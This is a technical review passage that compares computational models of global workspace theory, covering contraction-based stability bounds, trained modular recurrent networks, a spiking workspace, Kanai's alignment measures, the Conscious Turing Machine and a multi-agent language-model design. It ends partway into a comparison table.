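Slotine had published a similar result with Nicolas Tabareau in *Notes on Contraction Theory* (2006). Their condition for systems joined to a centre limits the sum of the squared connection strengths, so the modules do not all have to be equally weak. With λ = g = 1 and 5 networks, one module could connect at 0.9 and the other three at 0.2, since 0.81 + 0.12 is less than 1.

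### What the bound rules out

Under any given input, all trajectories of a contracting system converge. The system therefore cannot be bistable, because bistability requires two trajectories that stay apart, and without bistability it cannot show lasting hysteresis. If the input rises and falls quickly, the response lags behind it in both directions, which an experimenter could mistake for hysteresis. The gap between the rising and falling responses closes as the sweep slows down.

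Contraction also limits how sharply the response can change. If two inputs always differ by at most ε, the two responses eventually differ by at most ε/c, where c is the contraction rate. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) presents this finite gain as one of the theory's main practical benefits. With λ = g = 1, 5 networks and connections of 0.4, c is at least 0.2, so changing the input by 0.01 eventually moves the state by at most 0.05. With connections of 0.49, c could be as low as 0.02, and the same change could move the state by 0.5. A contracting workspace can therefore respond steeply to its input, but its response cannot jump, and it cannot hold its content indefinitely once the input has gone.

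The self-exciting unit violates the contraction condition at the midpoint of S. A one-dimensional system that updates in steps contracts only if its slope is below one everywhere, but the slope of S reaches 2 at the midpoint. In the continuous-time version, dx/dt = −x + S(x + I), the derivative of the right-hand side at the midpoint is −1 + 2 = +1, so nearby trajectories separate.

For a workspace whose connections are all excitatory, the bound falls exactly where activity starts to sustain itself. For example, if a workspace and four modules have one unit each, no internal weights, ψ = tanh, and every connection equal to ℓ, the bound is 0.5. At ℓ = 0.4, any activity dies away once the input stops. At ℓ = 0.6, the workspace settles without input at about 1.05 and each module at 0.47, or at the negatives of these values. This is not quite ignition, because the state of zero activity is no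 longer stable and the slightest noise would make activity grow. Adding a threshold to the curve, as S has, could restore a resting state. But the example shows that the bound prohibits the mutual excitation between workspace and modules that sustained activity in the simulated cortex.

### The network they trained

In their experiments, Ennis and colleagues trained a version with linear connections between networks, using a stability guarantee from *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) instead of the new bound. Each of these connections has a matching one in the opposite direction with the opposite sign (adjusted for the metric). If a workspace unit excites a module's unit, the module's unit inhibits the workspace unit. The two terms cancel in δᵀJδ, so training can make the connections any strength without affecting stability. With a nonlinearity such as tanh, the cancellation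 generally fails because the slope can differ at the two ends, which is why the nonlinear case needs a limit on connection strength.

Such a loop works against ignition, because the module's feedback reduces the workspace signal that caused it. Consider one workspace unit a and one module unit b, with da/dt = −a − wb + u and db/dt = −b + wa. With a steady input u, the workspace settles at u/(1 + w²), which is 0.2u when w = 2. Without the module it would settle at u. If the input stops, the activity circulates between the two units and decays at rate 1, however large w is.

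Each module in the trained networks has 32 units with sparse random internal weights, which stay fixed. Training changes only the input layer, the output layer and the connections between modules. The task is sequential CIFAR-10, in which the network receives a small photograph one pixel at a time and then assigns it to one of ten classes. Each linked pair of modules adds 32 × 32 = 1,024 trained weights, so the number of links can be calculated from the parameter counts.

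| Layout | Linked pairs | Trained parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 networks, workspace | 15 | 22,538 | 57.92% |
| 16 networks, all linked | 120 | 130,058 | 66.85% |
| 24 networks, random 5% of links | 13 | 24,074 | 34.23% |
| 24 networks, workspace | 23 | 34,313 | 62.59% |
| 24 networks, random 50% of links | 129 | 142,858 | 68.91% |
| 24 networks, all linked | 276 | 293,386 | 53.62% |
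| 32 networks, workspace | 31 | 46,090 | 62.50% |

The half-density network scored highest, at 68.91%, beating the previous record for provably stable recurrent networks, 65.72%, set by Kozachkov and colleagues. The workspace came within about six points of that score with less than a quarter of the parameters, and scored 61.52% and 62.32% in two repetitions. An LSTM with 68,000 parameters had scored 59.7% in earlier work. Networks without a stability guarantee have scored much higher, including S4, which reached 91.13% with 7.9 million parameters.

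The comparison with the 5% network supports the workspace layout less strongly than it appears to, because connecting 24 networks takes at least 23 links and the 5% network has only 13. Some of its modules could not communicate with each other. A fairer test would use other layouts with 23 links, such as a chain or a random tree.

Ennis and colleagues also enlarged the workspace. Accuracy rose to 63.72% with 64 units and 24 modules, and to 65.57% with 128 units and 32 modules, a model with 147,210 parameters. This agrees loosely with VanRullen and Kanai's advice that the shared space should be somewhat larger than one module's, though the larger models also had more weights to train.

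Stability limits memory in this task. A photograph has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel advances the network by 0.03 units of time, so a whole image takes about 31 units. If the system contracted at rate 1, less than a trillionth of a difference caused by the first pixel would remain at the end. At a rate of 0.1, about 5% would remain. The network must therefore contain some slowly contracting parts to use the early pixels.

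### Removing modules, and removing the constraint

After training, Ennis and colleagues set the weights of one network at a time to zero and measured accuracy after each removal. In the 24-network workspace model, accuracy stayed above 50% for more than half of these removals. Workspace models were generally much more resistant to losing a module than other layouts of the same size. But removing the workspace itself ruined performance in every case, and in the model with a 128-unit workspace, accuracy fell to chance.

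The modules had also specialised to some extent. Without module 9, the 24-network model mainly lost its ability to recognise deer, and without module 18 it never labelled an image "cat" or "dog". In the half-density network, nearly every module was necessary for recognising frogs, while no single module mattered much for recognising horses.

This is decent evidence that the modules use what they receive through the workspace. But the workspace layout is resilient partly because removing a module cuts only one link, compared with about eleven in the half-density network. The workspace also isn't a true bottleneck for the task, because every module receives the pixels directly and the output layer takes input from all the modules.

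Ennis and colleagues then trained a 16-network workspace without the opposite-sign constraint. It failed to learn, with its loss above 10²³ throughout training and its accuracy at chance by the end. Kozachkov and colleagues had seen a milder failure in a fully linked network, where accuracy on a digit task with shuffled pixels dropped from 96.7% to 47.0% without the constraint.

A workspace capable of ignition may still be trainable. The units in these networks use ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged, and the connections between networks are linear. Neither has a ceiling, so activity can grow without limit once the loop gain exceeds one. A saturating function such as tanh would supply the ceiling that ignition needs. A more relevant experiment would use saturating connections and compare a network kept inside the new bound with one allowed to exceed it. Ennis and colleagues call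 experiments with the new bound a priority for future work.

### Whether stability and ignition must conflict

Contraction as Ennis and colleagues use it is incompatible with bistability, but they acknowledge that global contraction in a constant metric is much stricter than what they expect of the brain. An engineer usually wants activity to stay within limits and small disturbances to die out. The self-exciting unit already meets both requirements, and several weaker guarantees allow such a unit.

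The simplest option is to require contraction only within a region. Lohmiller and colleagues state their theorem for a set of states that trajectories never leave, and the self-exciting unit without input has two such sets. Below an activity of about 0.28, the unit's slope is less than one and every trajectory converges to the low state, while above 0.72 every trajectory converges to the high state. An engineer could certify that the workspace is stable when empty and when ignited, without claiming anything about the states in between.

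Another option is to require that the modules come to agree, while leaving open what they agree on. *Symmetries, Stability, and Control in Nonlinear Systems and Networks* (2010) uses a notion of this kind, contraction towards a subspace, to analyse networks in which several synchronised groups coexist. For a workspace unit a and a module unit b, let

da/dt = −a + 1.5 tanh(b)

db/dt = −b + 1.5 tanh(a)

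The bound for two networks is 1, so this pair violates it. Broadcast is still stable, because the difference between a and b shrinks at a rate of at least 1 from every starting point, so the workspace and the module always end up with the same value. The content is bistable, since that value is either 1.29 or −1.29, depending on where they started.

The same pair also satisfies a condition called 2-contraction. Two small differences between trajectories, in separate directions, span a parallelogram, and 2-contraction requires the parallelogram's area to shrink even if one of its sides grows. In the two-unit example, the area shrinks as e^(−2t) whatever the connection strength. 2-contraction rules out endless oscillation under constant input, because a repeating cycle would enclose an area that never shrinks, but it permits several stable states.

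In the workspace with four one-unit modules, the calculation that gave a limit of 0.5 for contraction gives a limit of 1 for 2-contraction. Between 0.5 and 1, the workspace can sustain its own activity but cannot oscillate. Networks with many units have no such simple rule, but *A small-gain theorem for 2-contraction of nonlinear interconnected systems* (Angeli, Martini and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions for two systems joined in feedback. These conditions use gains that measure how strongly areas within each system and areas spanning both affect one another, and the product of the gains must be small enough. Neither system has to be contracting on its own, so either could contain a switch.

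Tabareau and Slotine's notes suggest putting all the bistability in one variable. They let a quantity s evolve on its own and drive a contracting system x:

ds/dt = (s_1 − s)(s_2 − s)(s_3 − s)

dx/dt = −x + f(s)

With s_1 = 0, s_2 = 0.3 and s_3 = 1, the first equation is a continuous-time version of the round-trip rule, with a threshold at 0.3, that the global latent workspace would need for ignition. The variable s settles at 0 or 1, and x then settles at f(0) or f(1). A workspace controlled by s would be easy to build and analyse, and it would have a threshold, persistence and dependence on history. But the modules do not feed back to s, so this design lacks the collective amplification of the simulated cortex, as does the program that copies high-scoring messages.

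Ignition that ends by itself comes closest to being compatible with contraction. Suppose that the self-exciting unit fatigues while it is on and recovers when it is off. Without input, runs that start at 0.49 and 0.51 both end at rest, but one falls straight back while the other first rises almost to 1. No constant metric can describe this as contraction, because the gap between the runs doubles at first. A metric that varies from state to state could in principle, if it treated states just either side of the threshold as far apart. Kozachkov and colleagues used only constant metrics, and they acknowledge that this may have restricted their models more than necessary.

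## Two workspace models built to show threshold or self-sustaining activity

Ennis and colleagues prove that their workspace is contracting, which rules out a second stable state that could hold content after the input ends. Two other models deliberately include self-sustaining or threshold-like activity. One is a small network of spiking neurons that learns to keep a digit active after the image disappears. The other is a mathematical framework for finding the workspace in a network, with its own definition of ignition.

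### A spiking network that learns to hold a digit

In *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network*, Volzhenin, Changeux and Dumas (2022) asked which biological mechanisms a network needs to master increasingly difficult tasks. They built their network in three nested levels.

At the sensorimotor level, a small visual network learns to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At the cognitive level, the network's output passes to a workspace of 80 excitatory neurons, and from there to a single motor neuron whose firing counts as pressing a button. The conscious level adds 20 inhibitory interneurons to the workspace. The excitatory neurons form two groups, which Volzhenin and colleagues wired by hand to the visual neurons for the digits 0 and 1. Every workspace neuron connects to every other.

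Most of the network's excitatory connections learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. For the interneurons, a connection strengthens whenever the two neurons fire close together, in either order. The network does not use backpropagation, the usual learning method in deep learning.

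The connections to the motor neuron also depend on reward. Each has a variable c that records recent pairs of spikes and then fades, and all of them share a dopamine level d, measured from its baseline. The strength s of a connection follows

τ_s ds/dt = c d

where τ_s is a time constant. A correct answer raises d above zero and a wrong one lowers it below zero, so the connections that were active just before the answer grow stronger or weaker accordingly.

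The network has to press the button for a 1 but not for a 0. In the easier version, called delay conditioning, the digit is visible for 150 milliseconds and the signal to respond covers the last 50. In trace conditioning, the digit is also visible for 150 milliseconds, but the signal comes after the screen has been blank for 200. The network can succeed at this version only if it retains some trace of the digit during the gap. Volzhenin and colleagues use trace conditioning as their test of conscious processing because studies of people have linked it to awareness, though they acknowledge that the link is debated.

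The excitatory workspace learned delay conditioning in fewer than 20 images and exceeded 95% accuracy as long as its neurons' spontaneous firing stayed within a suitable range. Its activity stopped when the digit disappeared. With some other starting parameters, the neurons excited one another into constant firing, which could not represent a digit.

Trace conditioning required the interneurons. With them, the network learned the task in about 150 images, and its workspace kept the digit active through the gap until a different digit replaced it. Accuracy exceeded 75% only when excitatory neurons made up 70% to 95% of the workspace and spontaneous firing was between 8 and 13 Hz. The best settings were 80% and 12 Hz. Performance was poor with either interneurons or spontaneous firing alone.

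Volzhenin and colleagues note that 20% inhibitory neurons matches the prediction of theories of balanced networks, and that 12 Hz falls within the brain's alpha rhythm. These matches are weak evidence about the brain, because the best rate of spontaneous firing in their visual network depended on the number of neurons, and the same may be true of a workspace with only 100 neurons.

### Persistence without a measured threshold

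The trained workspace clearly has self-sustaining activity, because it continues to represent the last digit during the gap, when it receives no input digit. Feedback is responsible, since the same architecture loses the digit when its internal connections have not yet learned to sustain it. The workspace also passes the history test, because the digit it represents during the gap depends on which digit came before.

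The experiments do not establish a threshold for entry into the workspace. Volzhenin and colleagues varied spontaneous firing and the share of interneurons, but they presented every digit for 150 milliseconds. Shortening the stimulus until it fails to start sustained firing, as Dehaene and Changeux did, would reveal a threshold if the workspace has one.

It is also unclear whether the workspace can stay empty. The results show one stable state for each digit, 0 and 1, but don't establish a stable resting state. Without one, spontaneous firing alone might eventually push the network into one of the digit states. Running the trained network on blank trials would settle this.

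It also differs from the simulated cortex in that a second digit erases the first, whereas an ignited assembly in the cortex blocked a second stimulus. The two results may be compatible, since a strong enough input also displaces the active unit in the pair of self-exciting, mutually inhibiting units. The digits in this experiment may always be strong enough to displace the earlier one, and weaker digits might show whether the workspace can keep its content when a second one arrives.

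The loop that sustains activity also runs entirely inside the workspace. In Volzhenin and colleagues' description, signals go from vision to the workspace and then to the motor neuron, without the feedback to lower levels that sustained activity in the simulated cortex. Because only one module writes to the workspace and only one motor neuron reads from it, the model is a better demonstration of working memory than of global broadcast.

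### Receiving, sending and alignment

Kanai, who proposed the global latent workspace with VanRullen, asks in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) how to identify from a network's dynamics which part of it, if any, acts as the workspace. Kanai calls such a part a Global Mediation Workspace. It must receive signals from the rest of the network, transform them, and send the result back.

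Let z be the state of the candidate part, u the activity arriving from the rest, and y what the candidate sends back. Near any given state, the dynamics are approximately

z_next = A z + B u, y = C z

Over L steps, the candidate's capacities to receive and to send are described by two matrices:

W_c = Σ A^τ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ

W_o = Σ (Aᵀ)^τ Cᵀ C A^τ

where τ runs from 0 to L − 1. A large eigenvalue of W_c belongs to a direction in the candidate's state that outside activity can drive strongly. A large eigenvalue of W_o belongs to a direction that strongly affects the outside. Writing λ_i for the i-th largest eigenvalue, Kanai defines

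C_spec = Σ √(λ_i(W_c) λ_i(W_o))

Q = Σ √(λ_i(W_o W_c))

A_spec = Q / C_spec

C_spec is the transfer that would be possible if the best receiving directions were also the best sending directions. Q, the realised mediation, is the transfer that actually occurs. A_spec, the alignment, is the fraction of the potential transfer that the candidate realises, from 0 to 1.

In a workspace of two units, suppose the modules drive only unit 1, with strength 1, only unit 2 sends signals back, also with strength 1, and a connection of strength a leads from unit 1 to unit 2. Over two steps, C_spec = 1 + a², Q = 2a and A_spec = 2a/(1 + a²). With a = 0, the workspace can receive and send signals, but none pass from unit 1 to unit 2, so C_spec is 1 and A_spec is 0. The alignment A_spec rises to 0.20 at a = 0.1, 0.80 at a = 0.5 and 1 at a = 1.

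Kanai tested the measures on an artificial network of 64 units, four of which formed a planted workspace. Other groups of units shared only some of its properties.

| Group of four units | C_spec | A_spec | Q | Independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted workspace | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.616 | 3.839 |
| Two receivers and two senders, barely connected | 2.775 | 0.145 | 0.401 | 2.961 |
| Densely connected hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 2.881 | 1.002 |

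The receivers and senders had plenty of capacity but poor alignment. The hub was perfectly aligned, but almost everything passed through a single channel. To rank candidates of the same size, Kanai multiplies Q by the number of independent channels per unit and by a measure of how many pairs of modules the candidate connects. The planted workspace scored highest of all 635,376 possible groups of four. A faster approximate search found the exact group in 45 of 50 other networks built the same way.

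### Ignition as a jump in alignment

Kanai proposes that ignition is a rapid rise in A_spec that depends on the network's state or the strength of the input. Before ignition, the workspace can already receive and send, but its receiving and sending are poorly aligned. Ignition opens an internal route between them, turning the unused capacity into network-wide access. This would explain how a weak stimulus can cause strong local activity without becoming globally available.

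Kanai simulated a system of four units with an activity-dependent internal gate (threshold 0.58, slope 14), applied inputs in 64 directions at various amplitudes, and measured the mediation per unit of input. Small inputs barely opened the route. Mediation per unit of input rose steeply at intermediate amplitudes, peaked at 1.005 at an amplitude of about 1.053, then fell to 0.744 at an amplitude of 2. The fall reflects saturation. The total effect, which is mediation per unit multiplied by amplitude, still grew from about 1.06 at the peak to 1.49 at an amplitude of 2, but more slowly than the input.

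This steep rise is not necessarily a jump. Suppose the connection a in the two-unit workspace follows a logistic gate with Kanai's slope and threshold, a = 1/(1 + exp(−14(m − 0.58))), where m is the current activity. As m goes from 0.4 to 0.58 to 0.7, the alignment rises from 0.15 to 0.80 to 0.99. The gate gives exactly one alignment for each activity level, as a steep softmax without feedback does, so it shows no hysteresis. Even a contracting workspace could contain a gate like this.

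A second simulation has the missing property, the same kind of hysteresis as in the self-exciting unit. A context variable with two stable states opens or closes the route. The route opens when the drive on that variable exceeds 0.305 and closes only when the drive falls below −0.305. With no drive, the overall mediation score is 0.0019 if the route was closed before and 1.249 if it was open.

However, the context variable does the switching here, and Kanai does not describe how the content passing through the workspace would keep the route open. The context variable therefore lacks collective amplification, like the separate switch variable that Tabareau and Slotine suggested.

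The definition also misses some systems that do ignite. In a workspace made of one self-exciting unit, A_spec is always 1, because there is only one direction in which to receive or send. With no input, Q is also the same whether the unit is on or off, because its S-shaped curve has the same slope in both states. A measure based on these local slopes therefore does not change when the unit ignites. Kanai could reasonably reply that a single unit is too simple to be a workspace. Even so, a change in alignment and a jump in self-sustaining activity can each happen without the other.

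Animal data do not yet settle whether alignment is the right quantity. Kanai applied the measures to brain recordings from four macaques over 11 days, comparing wakefulness with deep anaesthesia. For candidate workspaces of four recording sites, anaesthesia raised realised mediation (Q) to 2.13 times its waking value and C_spec to 2.36 times, while alignment (A_spec) fell to 0.91 times. The fall in alignment fits the proposal but is small, and realised mediation rose in animals that were presumably unconscious. Kanai presents the analysis as a check that the measures can be estimated from real recordings, and it does not test individual moments of conscious access.

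Kanai also acknowledges that the model leaves out how contents compete, why access is serial, and how one content suppresses another. The framework does predict that in the attentional blink, where people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession, the first target temporarily reduces the aligned capacity available to the second.

### The four tests and what training contributed

| Test | Spiking network of Volzhenin and colleagues | Activity gate of Kanai | Bistable context of Kanai |
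|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not tested | Steep rise, no jump shown | Yes, at a drive of 0.305 |
| Amplification | Yes, from feedback within the workspace | Gain rises with input, no feedback test | Not shown for the content |
| Persistence | Yes, until the next digit | Not tested | Yes, the route stays open |
| History | Yes, it holds the last digit | Not tested | Yes |

In the spiking network, persistence is partly designed and partly learned. The designers chose the two excitatory groups, the dense connections and the number of interneurons, and searched for a rate of spontaneous firing that worked. Training then set the strength of the connections within the workspace, and the interneurons split into two populations, each selective for one excitatory group, though the designers had not specified this division.

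The gates, thresholds and connections in Kanai's simulations are all designed. The simulations show that a network can have these properties, but not whether training would produce them. Neither model is tested on a task comparable to those of mainstream deep learning. Kanai's networks perform no task, and the other model answers a yes-or-no question about two of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, with a chance level of 50%.

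Trained networks would still suit Kanai's measures well, because a researcher can compute the networks' derivatives exactly. In one simulation with a planted workspace, a model fitted only to observed activity ranked the true group 36,319th with 500 time steps of data, and needed 32,000 time steps to rank it first. Methods with access to the derivatives ranked it first without needing that much data. These methods also failed when strong connections pushed the units into saturation, but Kanai attributes this to a real change in which group was mediating.

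### Other trained networks said to ignite

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, reports an "ignition-analogous" effect in agents that move around a small grid. Each agent has a workspace of four slots with 16 numbers each. It sees two cues, remembers them while it moves, and reports each when a signal appears. The agents learn by imitating a program that always acts correctly. Phua compares the full workspace with versions that have two slots and no slots.

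Phua's abstract describes gradual degradation as capacity shrinks, but the main text reports that the measures of access were similar at every non-zero capacity tested and collapsed at zero. The experiment varies the size of the workspace, not the strength of a stimulus. The collapse at zero follows from the design, because Phua routed the cues only through the workspace, so an agent without one cannot receive them. Phua explicitly does not claim a true phase transition.

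Each new item in these agents goes into the workspace's first empty slot, or into slot 0 if all are full, with no competition for entry. Phua measures the sharpness of ignition by how abruptly the workspace's total activation rises. Writing an item into an empty slot takes a single step, so an ordinary buffer would also show an abrupt rise on this measure.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) looks for ignition in language models that have no dedicated workspace. At every layer, a simple classifier predicts a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the model's internal state. Rahbar then fits an S-shaped curve to the classifier's accuracy across layers and uses the curve's steepness, β, as the index. Across twelve models, mean β was 130.0 for standard Transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a type of model that processes text without attention. In a control on eleven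 of the models, mean β was 11.8 with shuffled labels and 113.1 with correct labels.

The control is evidence that the index responds to real linguistic information, but the large values are hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/β layers, so a steepness of 130 means 0.03 of a layer. Measurements were taken only at whole layers, and a change between two adjacent layers would fit almost equally well with a steepness of 20 or 300. If the fits instead treat depth as a fraction of the whole network, a steepness of 130 is still only about 0.8 of a layer in a 24-layer model. Nearly a quarter of the fits reached the cap of 300. Rahbar reports that the gap between Transformers and Mamba remains when these fits are excluded, at 77.2 against 36.4, but the remaining fits are still limited by whole-layer measurements.

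The index also measures abruptness across depth, whereas the neuronal theory's ignition threshold concerns stimulus strength. Rahbar did vary signal strength by masking words, and predicted that stronger signals would produce steeper transitions. The data did not confirm this, and several models had their steepest curves when the signal was weak. Rahbar acknowledges that a standard Transformer's layers cannot show reverberation.

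One of the twelve models, Huginn-3.5B, has a loop that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Its steepness was 234.8 across repetitions, compared with 111.0 across depth. An igniting loop might improve abruptly from one repetition to the next, but so might a loop whose block completes most of its computation in a single pass. One could distinguish the two by starting the loop from two different internal states, giving it the same weak input, and checking whether the states converge.

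## Workspaces that hold one message at a time: the Conscious Turing Machine and language agents

Most of the workspaces described so far hold vectors, so the contents of several modules can blend in them. Two other designs pass discrete messages, and only one message wins at each step. One is the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model, and the other is a 2026 design in which language models act as the specialists. Both admit a single winner by design, so the important questions are whether a weak message can be kept out and whether winning helps a message stay.

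### The Conscious Turing Machine

Lenore and Manuel Blum, two theoretical computer scientists, wanted a model of Baars's theory as simple as Alan Turing's formal model of a computer, and named theirs after it. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, Blum and Blum (2020) describe the specialists as a huge collection of processors, each with its own memory. The workspace, which they call short-term memory, holds exactly one chunk at a time.

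A chunk contains a short message, the address of the processor that made it, the time, and a numerical weight. The size of the weight is the processor's estimate of how important the message is, and its sign shows whether the message is good or bad news.

At each clock tick, every processor places a chunk at the bottom of a binary tree. Neighbouring chunks compete in pairs, and the winners move up one level per tick until a single chunk reaches the workspace. On the next tick, all the processors receive it and it leaves the workspace. A new competition starts at every tick, so many are under way at once at different heights in the tree.

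### A four-processor competition

Each match is a weighted coin toss. Let f be a chunk's strength, which in the simplest version is the size of its weight. If chunks with strengths f_1 and f_2 meet, the first wins with probability f_1 / (f_1 + f_2). The winner then carries the sum f_1 + f_2 into its next match. Blum and Blum prove that chunk i's chance of winning the whole tournament is

P_i = f_i / (f_1 + ... + f_N)

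where N is the number of processors. In their example, four processors submit chunks a, b, c and d with strengths 1, 3, 2 and 4.

1. Chunk a meets b. Chunk b wins with probability 3/4, and whichever wins goes on with a strength of 4.
2. Chunk c meets d. Chunk d wins with probability 4/6, and the winner goes on with a strength of 6.
3. The two winners meet, and the one from the first pair wins with probability 4/10.

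Chunk b therefore reaches the workspace with probability 3/4 × 4/10 = 0.3, its share of the total strength. The chances of a, c and d are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If winners kept only their own strengths, b's chance would be 0.36 and a's only 0.06, and the chances would depend on how the chunks were paired.

Blum and Blum also considered a version in which the stronger chunk always wins its match, but the overall winner then depends on how the chunks are arranged. Suppose chunks a, b, c and d have weights 3, 3, 1 and 4. Chunk a beats b because ties go to the lower address, and it enters the final with their combined weight of 6. Chunk d beats c but enters with only 5, so a wins the tournament although d has the largest weight. If b and c swap places, d wins.

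The formula for P_i is a softmax at temperature 1 in which each score is the logarithm of f_i. A soft-weighted workspace would use these probabilities as mixing proportions, so 30% of its content would come from b, whereas in the Conscious Turing Machine b's message occupies the whole workspace 30% of the time. A processor that averaged the broadcasts over many ticks would recover something like the soft mixture, but each selection is discrete.

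### Relative strength and absolute thresholds

This tournament always has a winner. A processor with no message submits an empty chunk of weight zero, which loses to any chunk with positive strength. If every strength is zero, fair coin tosses decide the winner. Multiplying all the strengths by the same positive number doesn't change any chunk's chance of winning, so chunks with strengths 0.001, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.004 have the same chances as in the example. Message b can therefore be arbitrarily weak and still win three times in ten, provided the other strengths shrink in proportion.

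In Blum and Blum's general formula, a chunk's strength is the absolute value of its weight plus a multiple of the signed weight. They call the multiplier the machine's disposition. At the extreme disposition of +1, chunks with negative weights have a strength of zero, and Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, call such a machine manic. But if every chunk's weight is negative, one chunk still enters the workspace, and each has the same chance.

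Many weak chunks can also crowd out a strong one. To illustrate the advantages of a lottery, Blum and Blum imagine two chunks with values of about 1,000 while all the others have a "negligible" value of 1, and conclude that each of the two would win about half the time. This would be roughly right with a handful of processors, but their machine has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. One of the two strong chunks would then reach the workspace only about once in 8,400 ticks, or every 14 minutes at ten ticks per second. For their conclusion to hold, the other chunks would need values very close to zero.

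In the threshold test, b's strength rises from zero while its rivals' total stays at 7. Its chance of entry is 0.13 at a strength of 1, 0.3 at 3, 0.5 at 7 and 0.88 at 50. The curve is steepest at zero, whereas in an igniting system weak inputs have almost no effect. Single runs would still form two clusters, because b's message is either in the workspace or absent, so two clusters alone don't show ignition. Scaling all the inputs down together would distinguish ignition from a lottery, because an igniting workspace would stay empty while a lottery would still admit a message.

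An empty candidate would give this competition a rough cut-off, as it does for a softmax. Against an empty message of fixed weight θ, a lone message of strength v would enter with probability v / (v + θ), which still varies smoothly with v. Blum and Blum's account of sleep uses the same principle. A Sleep processor submits a chunk with a value high enough to keep the others out, though intense hunger may still wake the machine. Even if the sleep chunk were a thousand times as strong as all the others combined, another chunk would get through about every 1,000 ticks, or 100 seconds.

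### Thresholds after the broadcast

The machine has absolute thresholds, but they apply to messages that have already won. In the 2020 version, if the winning chunk's intensity reaches a constant L, every processor must set aside its current work and attend to the message. Intensity is the total the chunk gathered on its way up the tree. If L is 100, a thousand chunks with weights of 0.1 would trigger the interruption, whichever of them won.

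The 2024 version uses the chunk's own value instead. Above a built-in threshold, each processor must "unpack" the message by looking up the earlier broadcasts that its words refer to. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness as all the processors doing this at once, so a small change in value can produce a machine-wide response, which resembles ignition. But when the value is negative, processors must spend as much time as possible making it less negative, so the response counteracts the message that caused it.

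Their story of a newborn machine illustrates this. A gauge that detects a lack of oxygen submits chunks with increasingly negative values until one wins. The other processors have no procedure for this, so they trigger every kind of movement until a cry happens to open the lungs and the gauge returns to normal. The alarm lasts only as long as the shortage, so it would fail the persistence test.

The winning chunk also carries the sum of all the signed weights, which Blum and Blum call the machine's mood. The mood can sustain itself, although they do not describe it that way. In the 2020 version, a processor that cannot tell whether its message is good or bad gives it the sign of the current mood. Suppose the processors that are sure of their signs contribute a total of +10 and the undecided ones have weights of combined size 40. A positive mood then becomes 10 + 40 = 50 and stays positive,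 while a negative mood becomes 10 − 40 = −30 and stays negative. With the same undecided weights, a positive mood turns negative only when the total from the sure processors falls below −40, and a negative mood turns positive only when that total rises above +40.

This is bistability with hysteresis, and it depends on the broadcast because processors receive the mood through it. But the mood that sustains itself is a single number. When the disposition is not zero, a persistent mood can favour cheerful or gloomy messages without keeping any particular message in the workspace.

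### The "Theater of Mind" system

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, replaces the abstract processors with language models. The system, Global Workspace Agents, is designed to keep a group of models thinking without a new prompt for each step. Its workspace is text, and each cycle, which Shang calls a cognitive tick, has four phases.

1. **Perceive and retrieve.** An Attention agent reads the recent text and any new input, and writes one to three queries to a long-term archive. The results join the recent text, the input, and a fixed description of the system's character.
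2. **Think.** A Generator agent reads all of this and writes several candidate thoughts. A Critic agent gives each a score from −5 to +5 and a short comment.
3. **Arbitrate.** A Meta agent picks one candidate and chooses between two tags, one for answering the user and one for thinking further.
4. **Update.** The winning thought joins the recent text, and the other candidates drop out. If the tag calls for an answer, a Response agent rewrites the thought as a reply.

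The Meta agent, a language model, selects one candidate by judgement. Shang deliberately avoids always taking the highest score, because the agent may notice something the scores don't capture. Shang prompts it to choose the perspective that "feels most true, complete, and worth expressing" and to return that candidate's number.

The Generator must supply candidates and the Meta agent must choose one, so something always enters the workspace, even if the Critic scores every candidate at −5. The competition is relative, as in the Conscious Turing Machine. User input and retrieved memories enter the shared text without competing. The closest thing to a threshold is the choice between answering and thinking further, but this controls when the system speaks and has no fixed cut-off.

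The specialists hardly compete either. Shang's algorithm calls the agents in the same order on every tick, and all the candidates come from the Generator, so the competition is between several thoughts of one agent. Shang's text instead describes agents that respond when a broadcast calls for their expertise, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) likewise describes an event-driven broadcast among different agents.

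### What keeps the cycle going

The tag for further thought starts another tick. The unanswered input stays in the shared text with a note that the outside world is waiting for a response. The algorithm sets no limit on the number of ticks, so the Meta agent alone decides when to stop.

Shang also wants to prevent the agents from going round in circles. After each tick, the system converts the winning thought into a vector and measures its distance d_k from the centre of each of several clusters of thoughts. A softmax with temperature τ, applied to the scores −d_k, turns the distances into probabilities p_k. Their entropy H sets the Generator's own sampling temperature T, which controls how random its writing is:

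H = −(p_1 log p_1 + ... + p_K log p_K)

T = T_base + α exp(−βH)

Shang gives no values for the constants, so this example assumes three clusters, τ = 0.1, T_base = 0.7, α = 0.6 and β = 2. A thought at distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 from the clusters has an entropy close to zero, which raises the temperature to about 1.29. A thought equally far from all three has an entropy of 1.10 and a temperature of about 0.77.

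This acts like tiredness in the simulated cortex, because sustained content creates the conditions that end it. However, the formula measures how clearly one thought belongs to one cluster, not whether thoughts repeat. A new thought that clearly belongs to a new cluster also has low entropy and raises the temperature, while a system repeating one thought midway between clusters would have high entropy and stay near the baseline temperature. Shang's algorithm computes the entropy from several recent thoughts, which could fix this, but the formula uses only one.

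The algorithm also doesn't match the aim of continuous thought. Shang writes that an opening passage about a quiet evening in a library starts the first tick without human intervention. In the algorithm, however, the system waits for an external trigger before the first tick and again after each answer. Unless that waiting step can end without input, the system thinks for as many ticks as one request needs and then stops.

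Shang presents no experiments, so the claim that the design breaks deadlocks remains untested. Because Shang has published the code, it would be fairly easy to run benchmarks, compare the design with a single model, and test it with the temperature rule switched off.

### Applying the four tests

| Test | Message in the Conscious Turing Machine | Mood in the Conscious Turing Machine | Theater of Mind system |
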